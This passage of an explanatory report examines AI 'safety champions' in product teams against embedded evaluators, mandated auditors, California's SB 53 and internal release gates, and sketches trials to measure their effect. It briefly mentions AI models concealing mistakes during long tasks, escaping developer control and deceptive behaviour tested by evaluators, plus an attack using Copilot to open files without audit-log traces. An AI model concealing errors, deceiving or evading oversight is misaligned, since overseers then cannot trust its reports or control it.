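OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

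Access alone would not be enough. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is reported as saying that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions, a problem that champions and ethics staff have had for years.

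### Safety teams and auditors by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Microsoft, which has the largest known programme of responsible AI champions, is not one of the six.

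The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors have to be in place. An auditor hired in December will therefore start without knowing which standards the company has to meet. The timing may just be meant to get auditors in post early, but it also lets companies choose an auditor before anyone has defined a proper audit.

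Both commitments apply to companies, so a company could form a safety team and hire an auditor without giving the people in its product teams any new rights. The safety team might still help a champion, who could escalate problems to it. Whether that makes any difference depends on whether the team can hold back a release, and a company could satisfy the commitment as announced with a team that only advises.

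An audit of internal controls also checks a process rather than a product. The audits could reveal a lot about decoupling if the standards require auditors to examine what happened after reviewers objected to a release. If auditors only have to confirm that reviews took place, the audits will produce another count of activity.

### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, gives rights to rather few individual employees. It applies to developers of "frontier models", defined by the very large amount of computing used to train them. Its whistleblower section protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A full-time safety researcher clearly qualifies, but a designer who spends half a day a week as a champion might not, unless that duty is part of the job.

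A protected employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a protected role who has the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is roughly "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

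The company may not retaliate against an employee who makes such a report. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

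None of this pauses a release. A champion who reported a problem six weeks before launch could expect one update in that time. The law also would not help Ana, the tester in the pharmacy example, because her employer doesn't train frontier models and wrong painkiller doses are not the kind of catastrophe the law covers. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any industry, but only if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal, and bad design decisions are often legal.

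SB 53 could be more useful when combined with a release gate. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow it. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model until it passes a certain test, an executive who skips the test is breaking the law, and a protected employee can report it. The same promise in an internal slide deck would have no legal force. The law may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because they know specific promises can be enforced.

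### How the checks compare with a champion

| Check | Independence from the product team | Knowledge of the product | Timing | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety champion | Low, with the same manager and deadline | High | From the first design | Usually none |
| OpenAI's alignment tests | Moderate, since OpenAI runs them itself | High for the model, low for what customers build with it | Before release, in Astra's case | Yes, if leaders act on the results |
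| Embedded evaluators | High, but Anthropic grants the access and pays Accenture | Good on training and company procedures | During development and after | None listed, but METR can publish |
| Auditors under the Accord | High on paper, but the company hires them | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the contract | None announced |
| SB 53 protection | Lets an employee go outside the company | As good as the employee's own | Whenever the employee reports | None |

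Astra is the only one of these cases where a check is known to have stopped a release, and the company ran that check itself. Outside evaluators are more independent but have less power. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic wants to stay responsible for its own models, and an evaluator who could block a release would share the blame if a release went wrong.

### Do these checks make champions unnecessary?

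If a company will hold back a model that fails its safety tests, it may not need someone in every team to argue for safety. A required test still takes place when a team is behind schedule, and its result doesn't depend on whether colleagues like the person who ran it. It also survives staff turnover much better than a champion does. The test can even improve products that never fail it, because a product manager who expects a faulty product to be held back has a reason to fix it without being asked. By comparison, the evidence that champions reduce harm is thin, and a company with a limited budget could reasonably spend it on better tests.

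The usual reply is that a check just before release comes too late to influence the design. AI ethics staff found that a thorough fix at that point may mean missing the launch date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some harm happens even earlier, before there is anything to release. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. According to Apollo, such testing could not have caught several recent incidents, including one that involved Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. By that stage, a company may already be using a model internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model.

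However, Apollo presents this as an argument for embedded evaluators, not champions. Apollo had been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, and signed its agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later. If independent specialists can watch a model from the start of training, champions lose the advantage of being involved early.

Part of the answer is that there are too few evaluators. If METR's six evaluators had to cover Visma's 300 software teams, each would have 50 teams and could hardly sit in on their design meetings. The evaluators also concentrate on catastrophic risks and the company's overall safeguards, so they have little reason to ask whether a particular feature confuses parents. Many AI products are built by companies like the pharmacy chain, which buy access to a model and are unlikely to have evaluators of their own.

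Where a company does have a gate, champions could reduce both the delays it causes and the harm from faults it misses. In an invented example, 100 products each start with one serious fault, and the gate catches 80% of such faults. Without champions, it holds back 80 products and lets 20 faulty ones through. If champions get half of the faults fixed during design, including half of those the gate would miss, it holds back 40 products and lets 10 faulty ones through.

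The result is less impressive if champions find only the faults the gate would have caught anyway. The gate then holds back 30 products instead of 80, but 20 faulty ones still get through. The champions have saved the company a lot of time without making its products safer. This could easily happen if they learn what the gate tests for and prepare their teams to pass it.

A champion is therefore most valuable for finding faults that the central tests don't cover. These are usually specific to one product, such as a medicines assistant failing to ask the patient's age. Some central checks also need a person to trigger them, as a champion helped do for Microsoft's Copilot for Security.

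## What a champion needs to change an AI release, and how to test it

Hospitals, software firms and AI companies have tried to spread safety practices through people who don't have the final say over the work. The table compares how they did it. It also includes OpenAI's alignment tests as an example of a check that doesn't need a champion.

| Case | Workload | Authority | Turnover | Measured results |
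|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link nurses | Often no protected time | Can advise, and sometimes turn to a supportive ward manager | Amsterdam wards with a link nurse fell from 25 to 20 in four years | Better hygiene, but no clear fall in infections in controlled studies |
| Security champions | A day a week at Visma, often less in practice | Technical freedom at Visma, little backing at the e-commerce company | Few figures, but one firm's programme stalled when keen people left | Scores for security practice, no flaw counts |
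| Microsoft's responsible AI champions | Added to a full-time job, with no published hours | Advise, review and escalate to people who can refuse | No figures on departures | Number of reviews, but not of changed releases |
| AI ethics staff | Mostly full-time | Usually none over the product | Frequent reorganisations and some layoffs | Interviews only |
| OpenAI's alignment tests | No demand on a champion's time | Leaders held back a model | Do not depend on one person | One model held back, effect on harm unknown |

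Across the cases, when safety work is an extra duty, the main job tends to leave too little time for it. No controlled study has shown that champions reduce harm, mostly because hardly anyone has measured their effect.

These groups had different problems. Link nurses ran short of time. Most AI ethics staff worked on ethics full-time, but product managers could ignore them. Visma's champions officially had time for security and were mostly happy with their central team, yet security work still slipped when a manager put features first. A company that fixes only one of these problems may then run into another.

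In two cases, a safety concern clearly stopped a company from going ahead. OpenAI's leaders withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Microsoft's experts declined to support face recognition at traffic stops. A champion helped in the Microsoft case by getting the request to those experts.

### Six conditions

The cases suggest six conditions that would help a champion change a release: protected time, expert support, early involvement, a route to someone who can stop the release, protection from reprisal, and a trained successor. Nobody has tested all six together, or shown that a champion needs every one.

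A champion most obviously needs time. Three of the six Dutch hospitals that ended their link-nurse programmes blamed a lack of time and power. In OWASP's case study of a four-year security programme, the organiser's biggest early concerns were time and budget.

Managers can also take back time promised to a champion. In *'When everyone's responsible, no one is'*, Dina (2026) reports an operations leader's account of how their company agreed to protect 20% of an AI champion's time. Within a month, the champion's manager had taken it back because the workload had grown. That champion was promoting automation, which is supposed to make a team more productive. A manager has even less reason to give up hours for safety work that could delay a launch. But this is a single anecdote, and Dina heard it at a retreat run by Zapier, an automation company that was presenting its own solution and had paid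 for Dina's flights and lodging.

Zapier gives the people who lead its use of AI 30 to 40% of their working time for that role, and reduces their other duties by the same share. A Dutch hospital similarly compensated departments for their link nurses' hours.

However, link nurses in the Italian trial spent little time on training and meetings, and nurses on their wards still reported better precautions. A champion with one narrow task might therefore manage on an hour a week. A champion with no time will probably do little, but none of these studies compared champions with different amounts of time, so 20% is a guess.

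Champions also need experts to turn to. Sasse and colleagues found that all the champions at the e-commerce company felt let down by its security experts. Slides from a Ruhr University researcher's talk, published by the German security company cryptovision (2025), list similar obstacles, including a lack of guidance and difficulty finding suitable training. The list summarises existing research on security champions, so it may partly repeat Sasse and colleagues' evidence.

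Experts need to know how to support champions. In Dekker and colleagues' study, one infection-control practitioner said they were obliged to support link nurses but didn't know how best to do it. Another hospital trained nurses from wards and outpatient clinics together, and found that their knowledge differed too much for a useful discussion. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by training the champions for a medicines assistant and an image generator together.

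The evidence for expert support is moderate, but some of it counts against champions. In the pooled hospital trials, the apparent fall in infections came from specialists who worked without link nurses. Experts may produce most of the benefit, in which case a company would do better to hire more of them.

Problems are easier to fix when champions are involved early. AI ethics staff had good experiences working on products that were still ideas, and a champion helped get Copilot for Security into a stricter review early in development. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how its IT division reviews projects, a champion praises the workflow tool for bringing champions in during the design phase, rather than leaving them to hear about projects by chance.

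OpenAI withheld Astra after building it, which is evidence against treating early involvement as essential. A late check can work if the person who acts on it has enough power. There is a good case that starting early saves time and avoids arguments, but a much weaker one that it reduces harm, because nobody has compared the harm from products that champions saw early with the harm from those they saw late.

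If the product manager still refuses, the champion needs a required review or a route to someone who can stop the release. This is the strongest of the six inferences, partly because it is almost a matter of logic. If persuasion has failed and nobody else can intervene, the product is released. The Microsoft and OpenAI cases show that people with the final say sometimes use it, but two cases can't show how often.

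Some link nurses, however, made useful changes without any authority. In the Dutch survey, neither a written role profile nor support from ward management made a statistically significant difference to how well practitioners thought their programme worked. But the survey was small, and neither a profile nor management support is the same as a right to stop something. A more serious concern is that a required review achieves little if the reviewers can only comment. At the AI company with well-defined release procedures, ethics staff still had little influence over a major launch.

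A one-page document could give formal authority to Ana, the tester at the invented pharmacy chain. It might let her pause the launch by reporting the children's-dose problem to the head of the central safety team, who would have two working days to answer and could require a fix. The product manager could appeal only to an executive, who would have to give reasons in writing. The launch should stay paused until someone answers, because otherwise ignoring Ana's report would be the easiest way to overrule her.

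Protection from reprisal matters because a champion's right to object is worth little if they are afraid to use it. The best evidence comes from people in similar positions. A former head of AI ethics realised he would have no protection if he had to object close to a launch, and volunteers who investigated biased models sometimes risked their careers. None of the studies of champions describes one who was punished for objecting, which could mean that this rarely happens or that champions who expect trouble keep quiet. The inference that champions need protection is therefore plausible but weak.

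The most likely punishment for a champion who escalates a problem is a mediocre performance review. A company could reduce this risk by having the central safety team write the part of the review that covers safety work. It could also check whether champions who have escalated a problem get promoted as often as those who haven't.

The last condition is a trained successor. Suppose a champion stays for two years on average and a replacement takes six months to appoint and train. The team has no working champion for six months out of every 30, or 20% of the time. A trained deputy would close most of that gap. OWASP's account supports this condition, because the company's programme stalled when a few people left. The Amsterdam hospital counts slightly against it, because hand hygiene there kept improving as the number of wards with a link nurse fell. Succession planning probably helps a programme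 survive, but there is no direct evidence that it makes products safer.

### Trust and the power to block

One objection to letting champions block a release is that they will lose colleagues' trust. Champions are useful partly because people tell them things. A developer who expects that mentioning a fault to the champion will delay the launch may stop mentioning faults. The champion would then have the power to block a release but would not hear about the faults that could justify using it.

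Some evidence supports this worry. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* reports that champions benefit from not looking like outsiders who hold up progress, though it cites only one paper for this. A champion who regularly delays releases could lose that advantage. Microsoft may have had the same worry when it told its champions not to police.

The four-year programme in OWASP's case study suggests the opposite. Its champions became more popular after they took over some approvals from the security team, and presumably they could also withhold approval. However, the account comes from the programme's organiser, who does not say how often champions refused anything.

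A company can avoid much of the conflict by separating the right to pause a release from the right to decide what happens next. Ana would pause the launch and hand over the evidence, and someone outside the team would decide. Link nurses do something similar when they take a persistent problem to their supervisor. Ana's colleagues will still know that she raised the problem, but she won't have to defend the final decision to them every day.

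If every product that gives medical advice must go to the central team for review, Ana can also get a second opinion without accusing anyone of carelessness. She can spend her time helping colleagues prepare for the review, and use her right to pause a release only for problems the review misses.

Teams can also usually start with a limited launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes how Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and manage calendars, went to a limited group of users in March 2026 and became generally available in June. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, started with selected adults in the United States. A champion who asks for a small launch first will probably meet less resistance than one who asks for a cancellation. A small launch still exposes some people to the fault, so it suits uncertain or minor problems better than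 a known risk of giving children adult doses.

On balance, the objection is a good reason not to give every champion a personal veto, but it doesn't justify denying them any way to pause a release. Nobody has measured how much trust champions lose when they pause one, but a company could find out by asking colleagues, before and after a pause, whom they consult about safety problems.

### An excuse to shrink the central team

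Champions could also give a company an excuse to cut its specialists. An executive might argue that safety is now everyone's job, or that champions in 50 teams can replace a department. At one company that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, an employee was asked to continue some ethics work with volunteers after a senior full-time colleague was laid off. When Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team, an executive said more of the work would move into product teams, but nobody has shown that its champions programme caused the cut.

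The hours involved make the temptation easy to understand. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of Microsoft's actual workload. It uses the nearly 2,500 generative AI cases that Microsoft's teams submitted for review in a year, and assumes four hours per case and a 1,700-hour working year for a full-time employee.

2,500 reviews × 4 hours = 10,000 hours

10,000 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 5.9 full-time people

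Six specialists could do this work, or 30 champions could do it by each spending a fifth of their time on it (30 × 340 = 10,200 hours). In a budget, the champions appear to cost nothing extra because the company already pays their salaries.

Now suppose their managers take back half of that time, which is less than the manager in Dina's story took.

| | Promised time | Half the promised time |
|---|---|---|
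| Hours per champion per year | 340 | 170 |
| Total for 30 champions | 10,200 | 5,100 |
| Reviews at four hours each | 2,550 | 1,275 |
| Hours per review if champions do all 2,500 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The champions can leave about half of the products unreviewed or spend about half as long on each. The second is more dangerous because the company would still report 2,500 reviews, so nobody would see the shortfall in the figures. The company would need almost three more full-time people to make up the missing hours, and if it had cut the central team, nobody would be there to do that work.

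The four hours per review is the least certain figure in this calculation. Reviewing a menu assistant might take one hour, and reviewing a medical product might take several weeks. If each review took two days (16 hours), the same caseload would need about 24 full-time people, or 118 champions each spending a fifth of their time on reviews.

Six salaries are a small expense for a company the size of Microsoft, so the sum isn't an argument for champions, whatever the exact figure.

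Good champions also create work for specialists. At Visma, the feedback sessions with champions and developers raised more topics than the central team could handle. A company that appoints champions should expect to need more specialists at first. It could guard against quiet cuts to the central team by tying the team's size to the number of cases it receives. If the company can afford only champions or specialists, the hospital trials give a slight reason to choose specialists.

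### Faults a product team cannot fix

Even a champion who meets all six conditions can change only what the product team controls. An AI product usually combines a model with things built around it, such as instructions, filters, data sources and screens. Many of the model's behaviors come from training, which another team or company often does months before the champion first sees the model.

Microsoft describes this division of work for its image-generation models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. The model developers filtered violent and abusive images out of the training data. They then tested MAI-Image-1 without safeguards, found that it could produce some harmful images, and added filters. Product teams could check users' requests, steer the model towards cautious answers and inspect the finished images, but they could not change what the model had learned.

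Users of Copilot Health often leave out important facts, so the product team designed it to ask follow-up questions. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could mean the pain is more serious. Ana's assistant similarly needs to ask for a child's age when a parent doesn't give it.

The examples below, again from the invented pharmacy chain, show where a champion's influence ends.

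| Fault | Who can fix the cause | What Ana can do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not ask the child's age | The product team | Get the question into the design |
| The model makes up doses even when it has the right facts | The model's developer | Make the assistant quote an approved leaflet, or argue for another model |
| The model conceals mistakes during long tasks | The model's developer | Limit what it may do alone and report the problem |
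| An update changes the model's answers | The model's developer | Have the team repeat its tests before switching |
| The model causes harm inside the developer's company before release | The developer's safety staff | Nothing |

Model developers are starting to put checks earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it was shelving Astra, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and is already common in fields such as aviation. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, so this is more a proposal than an established requirement.

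OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. Champions in product teams mostly influence public release. A company that trains its own models could also appoint champions in its research teams, but they would need quite different skills, and the studies of link nurses and security champions provide little evidence of how well they would do. Embedded evaluators, who can watch a model during training, fit that job better.

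Champions also can't fix decisions made far above their team. If executives have promised investors a March launch or decided to sell an AI companion to teenagers, a champion can document and escalate the risks, but someone else has to change the plan.

### A trial that gives some teams a champion first

A company could find out whether its champions change releases by appointing them in two waves and choosing at random which teams go first. This takes little extra effort, because few companies can train champions for every team at once. It also seems fair, since every team eventually gets a champion.

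Choosing teams at random matters because managers would otherwise start with the keenest teams, which might have improved anyway. In the early Hong Kong trial of link nurses, practice also improved on the comparison wards, which had no link nurses. The groups should also be of similar size. Dekker and colleagues report that 24 wards in that trial got the teaching and three did not. If wards vary as much in one group as in the other, those 27 wards are about as informative as 11 split evenly.

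The test would mainly measure the share of releases that a team changed for safety. The company has to define in advance what counts as such a change, for example removing a feature, adding a safeguard or delaying the launch because of a possible harm. Correcting a typo in a disclaimer would not count. Two people from outside the teams could then compare each product's first registered design with the released version, without knowing which teams had champions. If the champions counted the changes themselves, the number might rise just because they write more down.

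Suppose teams without champions change 10% of their releases for safety, and the company wants to detect a rise to 15%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power), the standard calculation requires about 686 releases in each group. (The simpler formula used earlier for hand hygiene gives 682.)

That number is valid only if every release is independent, but releases from one team resemble each other because the same people make them. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. At 0, two releases from the same team are no more alike than two from different teams. At 1, a team changes either all its releases or none of them, so a second release from that team adds no information.

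With 20 releases per team and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the trial needs nearly twice as many releases:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

686 × 1.95 ≈ 1,340 releases per group

1,340 ÷ 20 = 67 teams per group

The company would need 134 teams, 67 with champions and 67 waiting for one. If each team releases something every two weeks, collecting 20 releases from each takes about nine months.

The intraclass correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. The answer depends heavily on it, so a company should estimate its own value from past releases before starting the test.

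| Releases per team | Intraclass correlation | Teams needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 41 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 67 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 51 |

A longer trial would still need many teams. Doubling the number of releases per team from 20 to 40 reduces the number of teams needed by only 16 per group, and at a correlation of 0.05 the trial needs at least 35 teams per group however long it lasts.

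Visma, with about 300 teams, could have run such a trial before it gave every team a champion, but the e-commerce company's five teams are too few. Smaller companies could pool their results or accept that they can detect only a large effect. For example, 20 teams per group would be enough to detect an increase in the share of changed releases from 10% to 20%.

The company should compare the groups as it first assigned them, even if some champions quit or lose their hours. Leaving those teams out would turn the trial into a test of champions with helpful managers. The company should also record the hours each champion actually gets, because a disappointing result means something different if most of them got only one hour a week.

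Teams that share a manager or a lot of code should go into the same group. Otherwise a champion's advice will spread to teams still waiting for a champion, and the trial will underestimate the effect. Some spread is hard to avoid because people change teams and talk to each other.

The company also has to decide what the waiting teams should get. Sixty-seven champions with a day a week each use about as much time as 13 full-time specialists. If the waiting teams get nothing, the trial can show only that champions are better than nothing. The company would learn more by giving those teams the same number of hours from additional specialists. Thandar and colleagues similarly call for studies of the cost-effectiveness of hospital infection-control teams as well as their effectiveness.

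A simple trial also wouldn't show which of the six conditions matters. To test formal authority, the company could add another 67 teams whose champions have the same time and training but no right to pause a release. That would bring the total to 201 teams, which few companies have. Authority is probably the best condition to test this way, because it costs almost no money to grant and is the one managers are most likely to resist.

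### Measuring harm after release

The trial needs to measure harm as well as count changed releases, because a changed release isn't necessarily safer. Ana's colleagues could count the filter for the word "child" as a safety change, even though it leaves much of the danger in place. Similarly, link nurses repeatedly improved practice without a clear fall in infections.

Serious incidents are the most direct measure, but they are usually too rare for a trial to detect a change. If 2% of releases led to a serious incident and champions cut that by a quarter, to 1.5%, the trial would need about 10,800 releases per group, even before allowing for similarities between releases from the same team. A trial with 1,340 releases would probably fail to detect that reduction.

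A company can get more information from each release by testing it. Before the trial, the central team writes difficult test cases for each product and keeps them secret from the champions and their colleagues. For the pharmacy assistant, these might be 2,000 questions from parents in many wordings. The team then runs the test cases on every release in both groups and records the share of dangerous answers. Because it checks both groups equally hard, the results aren't skewed by good champions finding more faults. The tests can still miss harm that nobody thought of.

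The company should therefore also measure outcomes for real users. It could take a random sample of conversations from the first 90 days after each release, while protecting users' privacy, and have reviewers count the harmful answers without knowing which group each conversation came from. It should also count confirmed complaints and incidents per user. Complaints alone would be misleading, because a champion might persuade the team to add a "report a problem" button, which could increase complaints without any increase in harm.

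Any such count depends on good records. For example, outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the usual audit log, but a separate logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer this way. Without the second system, it would have been much harder to rule out harm that had gone unrecorded.

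If teams with champions change more releases and their products give fewer dangerous answers, the company has good reason to keep the programme. If they change more releases but their products give just as many dangerous answers, the champions are probably persuading teams to change the wrong things, and need better training or a different central team. Dangerous answers could also fall while the number of changed releases stays the same, because developers who work beside a good champion start to design products more carefully from the start.
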